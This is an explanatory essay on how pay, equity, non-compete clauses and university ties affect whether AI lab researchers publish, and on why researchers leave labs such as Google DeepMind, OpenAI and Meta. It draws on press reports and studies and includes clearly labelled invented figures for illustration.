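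OpenAI's figures are less direct. Its stock awards averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). The Journal used financial data shown to investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, which adds that the awards equaled 46% of revenue, compared with an average of about 6% across 18 technology companies. In August 2025 OpenAI also gave research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars, CTech reports. In 2016, its new recruits could expect $300,000 a year in salary and target bonus.

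| Company | Figure | Basis | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $1.3 million a year | Company filing | Average employee, late 2026 |
| Anthropic | $43.9 million in equity, before costs and tax | Calculation from a filing | Average employee at the IPO |
| Anthropic | Around $10 million in equity | Outside estimate | Median employee at the IPO |
| OpenAI | $1.5 million in stock a year | Press report of investor data | Average employee, 2025 |
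| OpenAI | Several million dollars in one-time bonuses | Press report | Some research and engineering staff, 2025 |
| Meta | More than $1 billion | Press report | One recruit |

The averages cover all employees, so they don't show what a typical researcher earns. For Meta and Google DeepMind, even an average is hard to find, because Meta and Google employ many people outside AI. Kabir mentions the Meta recruit with the billion-dollar package, who left after a year. Large packages usually pay out over several years, so the recruit probably received only part of the money. Google DeepMind staff told Nolan (2026) that Meta and Microsoft were luring colleagues away with cash-heavy offers, but the article, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, gives no amounts.

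### Shares as a reason to keep secrets

Authors gain credit by publishing a useful method, but shareholders gain when competitors don't have it. This conflict matters especially at young companies valued for the profits they may make in the future. OpenAI lost around $38.5 billion in 2025, according to the audited accounts described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Investors nevertheless valued it at $852 billion when it filed for an IPO in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). A training method that rivals lack is one reason to expect large profits later.

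The effect on any one employee is smaller than it sounds. In the ICLR study by Miserocchi and colleagues, an acceptance raised a student's or postdoc's chance of working at a top technology firm by 5.7 percentage points. If such a job paid $300,000 a year more than the alternative (an invented figure), and the effect lasted five years, the paper would be worth about $85,500 in expected pay (0.057 × $1.5 million).

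Suppose an employee holds $10 million of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion, and that publishing her training method would lower the company's value by 0.1%, or $1.5 billion. She owns one part in 150,000 of the company, so her shares would lose only $10,000 and other shareholders would bear almost all of the loss. Even if a paper were worth only half as much to her as to the student, she would gain more than she lost by publishing. For her loss to reach $85,500, publishing would have to lower the company's value by nearly $13 billion. Likewise, if she invented a method worth $1.5 billion to the company, her shares would gain only $10,000.

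Unvested shares are a much stronger reason not to publish, because an employee normally loses them if the company dismisses her. If $4 million of her $10 million hasn't vested and she thinks publishing without permission carries a 10% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $400,000, almost five times what the paper was worth to the student. If her managers approve the paper, that risk disappears and she is back to losing $10,000. Equity therefore mostly gives employees more reason to follow whatever publication rule the lab already has.

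It may also influence the people who write the rule. A manager with $100 million in shares would lose $100,000 from the same leak, and gets little credit for a subordinate's paper. Anthropic's directors have some legal room to accept such losses because the company is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

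Owning shares does not make a researcher careful about danger itself. If the researcher with the voice-cloning method held shares in a company that sells speech software, she would have reason to hide the method from competitors but also to want it in a product. Fraudsters might then get the technique through the product, even if nobody published a paper.

The incentive also weakens as employees sell their stock. In *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Fore (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company's 2026 results. Anthropic seems aware that some applicants come for the money. Fore reports that it asks candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, but this is probably a weak test because most applicants can presumably guess the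 right answer.

### How to prove ability without papers

A researcher who has published nothing for four years still has to convince her next employer that she is good. Labs sometimes name the people who worked on a model. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, listed contributors by the part of the project they had worked on. An employer can learn from such a list that she worked on the project, but much less about what she achieved. If a report names 500 people and 50 of them did the hardest work, an employer who knows nothing else should give her a one in ten chance of being among the 50.

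Her colleagues know more, and a former teammate who now works for the hiring company can vouch that she rescued a failing training run without revealing how. People who have worked together tend to keep up with each other's careers. Nolan reports that two of the researchers behind AlphaFold, the protein program, followed their colleague John Jumper from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Tom Hurd, whose firm Zeki Data tracks AI staff, told Nolan that researchers who leave to found companies bring friends with them.

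Code, talks and social media are harder for a researcher to use as evidence of her ability. Code she wrote at work usually belongs to her employer, so she would need an open-source project of her own, and the lab may want to check her slides before a talk. An opinion posted on X is poor evidence that she can train a model, and the site is probably more useful for making contact with people. An employer can also test her directly in an interview, and she needs no reputation once she has been invited.

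Most of these substitutes work best for people already at the labs. A doctoral student at a little-known university has no former teammate at Anthropic and no credit for work on a lab's model. If labs start relying on private recommendations because so many of their own staff have no recent papers, she could find it harder to get noticed.

Recruiters who search public sources may overlook an insider who has no public record. Zeki compiled its data on 20,900 people at ten companies from public information, and Nolan warns that the count may be low. Zeki could check on all 29 AlphaFold 2 authors because the paper names them.

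### Non-competes and paid leave at Google DeepMind

Secrecy limits what researchers can show a new employer, and non-compete clauses can also delay when they start work there. Google DeepMind used these clauses to keep some staff, especially those working on Gemini, from joining rivals for months after they resigned, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). Some senior researchers had to spend a year on paid "garden leave". Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively. It is unclear how many people the clauses covered.

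Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that someone from DeepMind contacted him "in despair" every week to ask how to escape these terms. He was recruiting for a competitor, so he had his own reasons to publicise the complaint. But a former employee made a similar point to Business Insider, asking, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?"

A researcher on garden leave keeps her salary, but her knowledge goes out of date, and she may miss a rise in her next employer's shares. An award worth $1 million at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation would have been worth about $4.3 million at the IPO price nine months later, ignoring any new shares issued in between. A researcher who spent those months on leave and got her award only when she started work would have missed that gain.

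A recent paper would help her stay visible while she waits. But if she finished one just before leaving, the lab's six-month embargo might delay it until halfway through a year of leave, assuming the lab still chose to publish it.

British law allows non-competes if they are reasonable. California doesn't enforce them, and in 2023 it extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere, which led some researchers in Britain to consider moving to California. Labs there have to rely more on unvested shares to retain staff and on confidentiality agreements to protect secrets. Colleagues' recommendations probably also matter more there, since former teammates can be working at a rival company within weeks.

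### Do researchers still care about authorship?

Stern found that biologists accepted about a quarter less pay for jobs that let them publish. At that discount, a lab that forbids papers would have to offer $400,000 to match an open job paying $300,000. Anthropic's average cost per employee is more than three times that. The average includes people who aren't researchers, and AI researchers may value papers more than biologists do, but even someone who cared twice as much about publishing would have a strong financial reason to take a job that forbids it.

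Pay is less decisive when all the labs competing for a researcher are rich. The Google DeepMind staff whom Nolan interviewed blamed recent departures on rivals' money and pre-IPO stock, but also on low morale and frustration at Google's place in the AI race. Some researchers felt that work on Gemini was displacing the open-ended science they had joined to do, and Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have made the lab less attractive. These changes happened at about the same time, so the effect of the rules is hard to isolate. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their training methods secret, which suggests that many who moved there were not mainly looking for more freedom to publish.

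Carlini is a clearer case. He complained about paper approvals before he moved to Anthropic. He was already well known and could expect good offers from several labs, so he was free to choose partly on publication. Kabir doesn't say why the recruit left Meta's billion-dollar package, so it is unclear whether that is another example.

Wealth could even make credit matter more. Another million dollars changes little for a researcher who already has ten million, and it can't buy her peers' recognition. If enough senior researchers feel this way, labs may have to offer them more freedom to publish as well as more shares. This is speculation, since nobody seems to have surveyed researchers before and after they became rich.

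Students and academics aren't paid to give up publication credit. A doctoral student gets no shares for withholding her voice-cloning method, and a professor's salary doesn't rise because she kept a result private. A student who later wants to join a frontier lab will probably need papers to get in.

High pay at the labs may therefore increase the pressure on people outside them to publish. If the job a student hopes for pays $1 million a year more than the alternative, rather than $300,000 more, the same 5.7-point effect makes one accepted paper worth $285,000 to her. The study didn't measure the effect on her chances at OpenAI or Anthropic, which could be larger or smaller.

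## Do researchers leave when they cannot publish?

A few well-known researchers have said they left an AI lab partly because of limits on publishing. It is much harder to tell whether many others leave for the same reason. Google DeepMind has competed less successfully for staff since 2023, while its publication rules got stricter. But over the same years rivals raised pay, Google pushed its researchers towards products, and OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public.

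### What Zeki Data counted

DeepMind used to boast that nobody ever left, according to Fortune (2026). Zeki Data's figures give some idea of how much that has changed. In August 2026, Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. Nolan reports that it counted research scientists, applied scientists, machine learning engineers and similar technical staff, and left out managers, executives, interns and people who deal with customers.

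In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these people for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about 2. For 2025, Zeki put the ratio at 3 to 1 for Meta, 5.7 to 1 for OpenAI and 22 to 1 for Anthropic. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Zeki found that no major AI lab had lost share more steeply in any region.

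These figures don't show how likely a DeepMind researcher is to leave. Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers loses 50 a year and hires 600. Its ratio of hires to departures is 12 to 1. If it then cuts hiring to 100 and still loses 50, the ratio falls to 2 to 1, although its researchers are no more likely to leave. The regional share measures only hiring, and it could have fallen a long way just because rivals grew. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%, compared with 27% at DeepMind.

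Publication rules may matter more to hiring than to departures. A researcher who cares a lot about papers can easily turn down an offer, but leaving a job may mean losing unvested shares and spending months under a non-compete clause. If such researchers stopped joining DeepMind, its ratio would fall just as it would if they were leaving.

Zeki also compared the specialisms of people who joined and left DeepMind. Over twelve months, 19.2% of those who left worked on language models or on models that handle images or sound as well as text, against 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind gained people in robotics and in machine learning for science. This roughly fits the idea that its embargo on generative AI papers drove people out, but rivals were probably bidding hardest for the same specialists, and DeepMind was expanding in robotics anyway.

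Departures from the AlphaFold team, which worked on proteins, are harder to blame on that embargo. Of the 29 authors whom Zeki tracked, 13 have left since the paper appeared in 2021, or about 11% of those remaining each year. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year, some of them to Gemini.

### Whether the departures followed the rules

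Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's decline coincided with its tighter publication rules. However, people were leaving for other reasons well before the press reported the six-month embargo in April 2025. *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) used LinkedIn profiles to count 16 former employees who had founded companies in the previous twelve months, up from 7 the year before. None of the people it quotes complained about publishing. One researcher said he had left partly because he doubted that his fundamental research would survive the push for products, and a founder wanted to release things to users faster than a large listed company would. An investor said recruiters were offering DeepMind researchers salaries of $700,000 or $800,000.

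Publication rules may still have contributed to some departures. Jeff Dean had already restricted papers at Google's research division in February 2023, and some of the people who left DeepMind that year may have expected stricter rules. Dean left Google in August 2026, but probably not because of the policy, since he had announced it.

Other figures also suggest that the outflow began early. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that DeepMind engineers were almost 11 times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to move to DeepMind, according to Fortune (2025). The ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic was 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. The article appeared about two months after news of the embargo, so SignalFire probably counted mostly earlier moves.

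The date of a job change can also hide the effect of publication rules. A researcher who resigned over the embargo in mid-2025 and then had to wait out a one-year non-compete would have appeared at her new employer in mid-2026. Anyone working from public profiles might attribute her move to whatever was in the news by then.

### Where the leavers went

Where researchers went is more informative than when they left. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) or OpenAI (14%), which also restrict what their researchers publish. Someone who used to train Gemini and now trains Anthropic's models is no freer to describe her methods. A safety researcher could gain more from the move, as Carlini expected to, because Anthropic publishes much of its safety work. It is unclear how many of the other 40% went to universities or non-profits, where they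 could publish more freely.

More open labs aren't always better at attracting and keeping staff. OpenAI keeps its training methods secret, yet in 2025 it had a better ratio of arrivals to departures than Meta, which had released many of its models for anyone to download. If freedom to publish were the main attraction, one would expect Meta to have had the better ratio.

Many researchers who leave may be reacting to a change in their work that also affects how much they can publish. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". When DeepMind moves a scientist from open-ended research to Gemini, she loses work she enjoyed and much of her chance to publish. If she resigns, even she may not know which loss mattered more.

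### Brundage, Cunningham and LeCun

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as an adviser on preparing for more powerful AI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable in a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but for him the limits had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and felt he had done much of what he had set out to do there. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

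This is strong evidence that publication limits contributed to his decision. He gave the reason at the time, under his own name, in a post that praised OpenAI and encouraged most people to consider working there. It is much weaker evidence that looser rules would have kept him. He wanted to write about AI policy as an independent voice, which he couldn't do while working for OpenAI, however much it let him publish. He also expected to lose access to some information about the latest AI, so leaving had a drawback for his research.

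The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing unfavourable findings from its economic research, such as data on jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two employees had quit over this.

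Soon afterwards Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a memo to staff that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects", according to the summary in Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. That is a reasonable view of what a company should do for people whose jobs its products may threaten, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI held back particular findings. The team did publish a flattering finding, that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, but a single favourable result proves little. To judge the complaint, outsiders would need to know which studies the team finished and what happened to each.

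The evidence about Cunningham is only moderately strong, because his message reached the public through unnamed sources, but his next job supports it. He went to METR, a non-profit, where he works on measuring AI capabilities, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. METR has no shares to offer, so he can't have moved for the prospect of an IPO. The dispute was about findings that might embarrass OpenAI, and a study of job losses isn't dangerous the way a voice-cloning method is.

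Yann LeCun's departure from Meta is the weakest of the three cases, because he may have had other reasons to leave. He had reportedly considered resigning over the extra review of his lab's papers, and in November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to found a company. But in June of that year, Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence division. According to Fortune (2025), the reorganisation changed whom LeCun reported to.

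LeCun later told the Financial Times that Wang had no experience of how to do research or of what would attract or repel a researcher (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*). LeCun had also rejected the language models Meta was betting on. Either disagreement might have been enough to make him leave. The publication review probably added to his frustration, but the account of his anger about it is second-hand.

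### What the founders have published since

Founders can set their own publication policy, within the limits their investors accept. If they left their old labs mainly to publish, their new companies should publish a lot, but the record so far is mixed.

| Company | Founders came from | Stated plan | What it had released |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Meta | Academic papers and some open-source technology | No model by March 2026 |
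| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | Model weights, but not datasets or full training pipelines | A model's weights and a technical report, October 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | To share its science publicly | No papers by 14 November 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | Weights of a second, smaller model after testing | A model's weights, July 2026 |

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, comes closest in its plans to the kind of lab he used to run. It intends to publish academic papers and open some of its technology, according to a TechCrunch report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Opening only some of it would still let AMI keep its most valuable work private.

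Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in early 2024 and founded Reflection AI, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. They left at least a year before the press reported the embargo. According to Particle News, Reflection planned to give away its models' weights but keep its datasets and full training pipelines private so that it could sell AI systems to companies and governments. Antonoglou said in *Inside Reflection* (Heath, 2026) that he hoped to release the world's most powerful open-weight model later that year.

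Turing Post reports that Reflection released the weights of its model Beam on 16 October 2026, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. According to FutureSearch, Beam ranked only tenth among open-weight models on one index, though Reflection presented it as a quick preview trained in less than four weeks. Reflection has kept its promise to open the weights, but it does not yet lead the field as it hoped to. Other researchers can run and adapt Beam, but they can't reproduce its training without the data and the pipeline.

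David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and later hired four of his former DeepMind colleagues, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026). Silver said in an October podcast that the company intended to "publicly share" its science. By mid-November it had published only an introductory note, according to FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026).

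That doesn't prove the company is secretive, since it is young and still building the systems it needs for its experiments. But FutureSearch's median forecast for the company's first paper, benchmark result or public demonstration is November 2027. If that is right, someone who joined in early 2026 will have waited more than a year and a half for a paper, three times as long as DeepMind's embargo. Silver can wait because his reputation was secure before he left, but a recent graduate on his team may not be able to.

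Thinking Machines, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released the full weights of its first model, Inkling. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company concentrates on helping customers adapt models instead of competing for the top test scores. Open weights therefore suit its business. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has published nothing in more than two years. In 2016 he favoured openness at OpenAI as a way to recruit, but he evidently saw no need for it at his own company.

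These founders' policies seem to depend more on how each company hopes to make money than on a shared wish to publish. Reflection and Thinking Machines can earn money from customers who use an open model. Ineffable and Safe Superintelligence are looking for a new route to superintelligence, and they would lose more by showing competitors their progress.

### How to separate publication limits from other causes

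An economist could test whether the embargo made people leave by comparing researchers it affected to different degrees. Within generative AI, it should have mattered more to people who often wrote papers than to teammates who rarely did, while rivals wanted to hire both. If the embargo made people leave, departures should have risen more among the frequent authors than among their teammates, and a gap of that size shouldn't have opened in fields such as robotics. The following figures are invented to show the calculation.

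| Group at the lab | Left in the year before | Left in the year after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, frequent authors | 6% | 15% | 9 points |
| Generative AI, others | 6% | 11% | 5 points |
| Other fields, frequent authors | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Other fields, others | 5% | 7% | 2 points |

In generative AI, departures rose by 4 points more among frequent authors than among their teammates, compared with 1 point more in other fields. The embargo would then account for about 3 of the 9 points. This estimate would be too high if rivals became especially eager to hire well-known authors in generative AI that year, since papers make people easy for recruiters to find.

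Labs' internal review records would give a better answer. An economist could compare researchers whose papers management blocked with colleagues whose similar papers it approved, much as Miserocchi and colleagues compared rejected and accepted authors at ICLR. If the blocked researchers left more often, pay and product pressure would be poor explanations, because both groups faced them. Only the labs have these records, and they have little reason to share them.

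Tracking what researchers publish after they leave would also help show why they left. A researcher who moved for the freedom to publish should produce more papers in her new job, or at least papers on subjects her old employer restricted. Someone who moved for money might accept publishing less.

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 allows a partial test, using only public information, of how much shares attract researchers. New recruits can no longer get shares before the company lists, while DeepMind's publication rules don't seem to have changed. If far fewer people move from DeepMind to Anthropic in 2027, the chance of a windfall was probably a large part of the attraction. If people keep moving, the remaining explanations include publication, ordinary pay, the work itself and the wish to join former colleagues.

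## How do university posts and internships bring lab research into print?

Some researchers at AI labs are doctoral students on internships or professors who have kept their university jobs. They need papers for their academic careers, and companies want to stay on good terms with them, so they often have a stronger case for publishing than ordinary employees. But companies can choose which projects to give them. Since the largest labs became more secretive in 2023, their papers have probably revealed few of the methods that labs most want to protect.

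### How a dual affiliation works

A professor with a dual affiliation holds both a university post and a company post. In 2018 Yann LeCun of Facebook's AI lab was spending 80% of his time at the company while remaining a professor at New York University, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). His colleague Rob Fergus also divided his time between Facebook and NYU. Facebook (2018) named six other researchers with similar arrangements, at universities including McGill and Tel Aviv, and said they could keep teaching, supervising students and publishing regularly.

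Professors had long advised companies for about a day a week. Patel, Rexford and colleagues interviewed academics, companies and officials for *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) and found that many professors now split their time evenly between the university and a company, or spent only one day a week at the university. Some of these arrangements had no end date.

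The University of Washington limits how much time its computer scientists can spend working for companies. After two years of ordinary leave, they can apply to spend up to a third of their time at a company indefinitely, or up to half for four years. Those who choose half must cut back to a third after the four years or resign half of their faculty post. In January 2024, 19 of the computer science school's 75 tenure-track professors were working jointly for companies such as Google, Meta and NVIDIA, according to *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024) by UIDP, a membership group for universities and companies that work together.

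Ownership of the results can be hard to settle. Suppose the researcher with the voice-cloning method is a professor who spends half her week at a company that sells speech software. UW CoMotion, the University of Washington's commercialisation office, warns in *Aligning your UW role with your startup founder role* that outside contracts often claim inventions so broadly that they can accidentally cover university work. UIDP's *Joint Employment Letter* (2021) is a template in which the company acknowledges that a professor's university work is independent of her work for the company. Patel and colleagues describe other solutions. The company may get an automatic free licence to use what she invents at the university, she may keep the two kinds of work strictly apart, or she may put everything in the public domain.

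A licence to use the voice-cloning method wouldn't by itself let the company stop her from publishing it, but a confidentiality clause might if the method drew on something she had learned at work. Patel and colleagues found that even professors who gave companies only a fifth of their time were signing employee contracts with non-disclosure and non-compete terms. UIDP (2020) lists the ability to publish and rights over data among the points a joint-employment agreement should cover.

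Universities don't normally approve professors' papers in advance, so the company is usually the only employer that can block one. Facebook used this power lightly in 2018. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who had joined its lab, told Axios that researchers could publish results that reflected badly on the company. LeCun told GeekWire that Facebook was "not too possessive about IP" and never used its patents to stop others from using its technology. A professor who joined on that understanding would have had no guarantee that it would last, and Meta added extra review in 2025.

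Facebook also paid for doctoral students who worked with its researchers and their own professors, or on topics that interested the lab. A student may not know what her supervisor has signed, so Patel and colleagues recommend telling students before they join a project whether a company has first rights to the results. They had also heard of students who worked on other problems and quietly complained that they saw too little of their supervisor. The University of Washington gives students another faculty adviser if they work with a professor on company research.

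### The 2018 dispute

In 2018 Facebook was opening labs in Seattle and Pittsburgh and hiring professors from nearby universities. Ben Recht of Berkeley and two other computer science professors criticized dual affiliation in a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". They argued that it harmed students and held back research and innovation, Axios reports. Dan Weld of the University of Washington accused companies of "eating the seed corn", because a department that lost its professors would struggle to train new researchers.

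Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, objected mainly to how Facebook's joint posts divided professors' time. He believed that Facebook had first asked University of Washington professors for 80% of their time, which would have left too little for teaching. He asked GeekWire whether the company's motto had become "Move fast, and break academia". Etzioni had a stake in the matter, since Facebook had just hired Luke Zettlemoyer from his institute. But he didn't oppose joint posts. His institute also let researchers keep their university jobs, and he suggested an even split.

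LeCun replied that Facebook hired only one or two people from each university, gave the universities millions of dollars and set up labs nearby so that professors didn't have to leave. Doctors and lawyers had combined teaching with practice for years. He also said that Facebook needed universities to train its future staff, and that it would be stupid to "kill the pipeline" (Vanian, 2018, *Facebook's Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs*).

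The effect on the university depends largely on what the professors would have done otherwise. If Facebook takes 80% of a professor's time, the university keeps 20%, which is a large loss if she would have stayed full-time but a small gain if she would have left altogether. Ignoring any money from the company, the university gains teaching and research time overall only if more than 80% of the professors who accept such an arrangement would otherwise have left. With Etzioni's even split, the threshold is 50%.

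Neither side had data on this. In 2018 Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington called the recruitment of top professors a tragedy of the commons, but he later defended joint posts, saying that "having half a faculty member is better than having zero". In a January 2020 survey of 221 computing department chairs, the 105 who replied saw more benefits than drawbacks in dealing with industry, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2020). But the survey covered all kinds of industry engagement and didn't ask students. The Computing Research Association (2025) still listed neglect of students among the pitfalls of dual appointments, and suggested that universities could restrict these appointments to tenured professors.

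The critics worried more about which questions companies would choose to study than about secrecy. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University told Axios, for example, that an academic might ask how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might ask whether sad posts keep people online for longer. A professor at such a company might never study the first question, even if she published every paper she wrote.

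### Why interns press for a paper

A doctoral student's internship at a company usually lasts about three months, and then she goes back to a university that expects papers from her. She needs them to finish her degree and get a job. If she leaves the company without work she can publish, she has lost a summer of research, though companies pay interns more than universities pay research assistants.

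The lab has reasons to help an intern publish. Patel and colleagues observe that companies compete for doctoral students and try to stay in touch with them throughout their studies. An intern who publishes a good paper may come back as an employee and recommend the lab to her friends, while a lab that blocks the paper may also annoy her supervisor. Companies sometimes extend internships so that students can finish their research. Hall, Jain and Sarkar (2025), in *Breadth of Practices in Academia-Industry Relationships*, describe the movement of students and staff between universities and companies as a proven way to build cooperation. But a lab that can offer graduates a fortune in shares may worry less about disappointing a few interns.

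An intern's contract matters more than her university's rules. *Intellectual Property* (2026), the policy of Memorial University in Canada, doesn't apply to students whom outside organisations employ as interns; the employer's policies apply instead. Frontier labs don't seem to make their intern contracts public, so it is unclear whether any contract guarantees interns a paper or sets a deadline for the lab to review one.

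Suppose a student finishes the voice-cloning method on 31 August 2026, the last day of her internship. If the lab approves the paper by mid-September, she can submit it to ICLR. If the lab holds it for six months, she misses both ICLR and ICML and must wait to submit to NeurIPS in the spring. If NeurIPS keeps its usual calendar, she will have a decision about a year after she left. She has probably lost access to the company's data and computers, so she depends on former colleagues to run any experiments that reviewers ask for.

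If the lab refuses to let an intern publish, she is in a weak position. The company normally owns the work she did as its employee, and her duty of confidentiality continues after she leaves. She can ask to publish a shorter version, or repeat the work at her university with public data if her contract allows it, but she may be unable to use the original results even in her thesis. A permanent employee whose paper is blocked keeps her salary and colleagues who know what she did. Nobody seems to have counted how often labs block interns' papers.

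An intern has the most influence before she starts, when she can ask for a project the lab is willing to publish. The lab also has a reason to choose such a project, because it avoids a dispute over publication when the internship ends. Choosing projects this way probably does more than formal review to keep sensitive work out of interns' papers, because interns never work on it.

Fellowships can make publication an explicit goal. Anthropic's Fellows Program, announced in late 2024, pays outside researchers to work on AI safety for several months and aims for each project to produce a public result such as a paper. Fellows work mainly with open models and public interfaces, so they can publish without revealing how Anthropic trains its own models. Facebook's earlier fellowships supported doctoral students, and its Paris lab expanded one programme from 15 students to 40.

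### How many papers have university and company authors?

Most research papers from companies also have a university author. In language processing, 27.65% of papers published between 2000 and 2024 had at least one industry author, but just 2.68% had only industry authors, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025). About nine in ten papers with an industry author therefore also had an author from outside industry.

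Companies' share of papers at AI conferences seems to have peaked around 2020. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted affiliations from 20,549 papers at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. The share written jointly by industry and academia rose from about 2018 to 2020 or 2021, then fell until the data ended in 2023. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that the share of experimental papers with an industry author also peaked between 2018 and 2021, then declined markedly to 2024. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, found that collaboration with industry was shrinking in machine learning, while research on the web and information retrieval remained strongly industry-driven.

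The share of papers funded by large technology companies fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) suggests that companies may have moved some of their work away from conferences. Preprints are a way to check this. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) used a language model to classify authors' affiliations on AI preprints on arXiv.

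| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 12,520 | 44,832 |
| Identified as joint university–company papers | 2,528 (20%) | 7,441 (17%) |
| Affiliation unknown | 4,021 (32%) | 16,462 (37%) |
| Joint papers in a sample of the unknowns | about 19% | 30% |
| Estimated joint share of all preprints | about 26% | about 28% |

The share of joint papers has hardly changed if one includes an estimate of those the model could not identify. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of the unknown papers from each year by hand, and many were joint papers. The estimate assumes the same proportion among the remaining unknowns. Without it, the share appears to fall. Because the samples are so small, the 2025 estimate could easily be 5 points too high or too low. The series begins when the conference share was near its peak, so it is some evidence that joint work continued after companies became less visible at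 conferences.

Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether universities and companies work together as often as they would if authors teamed up at random. Their index divides the actual share of joint papers by the share expected at random. If 80% of authors were academics and 20% worked in industry, a random team of five would include both kinds 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵). If 27% of five-author papers were joint, the index would be 0.27 ÷ 0.67, or 0.4. The actual index was well below 1 in all the main subfields. People mostly write papers with colleagues in their own building, so a low index doesn't show that companies are blocking joint work.

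These counts can't separate dual affiliations from ordinary collaboration. A paper can count as joint if a professor writes it alone but lists both her university and her company. If an intern lists only the company, the count can miss her university's part in the paper. The totals also include companies of every size, so they could stay the same even if frontier labs published much less with universities, as long as smaller companies published more.

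### Do these papers contain important methods?

University posts and internships have brought lab research into print in the past. Aidan Gomez, one of eight co-authors on the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, was a University of Toronto student interning at Google. A 2024 study summarised in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that papers by industry teams were more likely than others to be disruptive and highly cited, and that they proposed more state-of-the-art models, so companies were not publishing only their minor work.

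But most of that record predates the labs' tighter rules. A company that now published a method as valuable as the transformer would help the rivals it is trying to outspend. Ahmed's study of job advertisements found that companies recruiting AI staff already tended to publish their less commercially valuable work. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that joint papers did not differ significantly in content from other papers, but a paper can cover the same subject as a company's best work and still leave out what makes that work valuable.

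Companies also seem to document their published papers more fully than academics do. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* reports that industry papers overtook academic ones on many measures of reproducibility from 2018 onwards, while industry's share of all papers later fell. Companies may have become more careful, or they may increasingly choose to publish papers whose details they don't mind sharing.

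A better test would take the methods that outsiders now know the leading models use and check whether the first public description of each came from a joint paper, a company alone, or a university group that discovered it independently. If joint papers rarely came first after 2023, professors and interns were no longer bringing the labs' most important methods into print.

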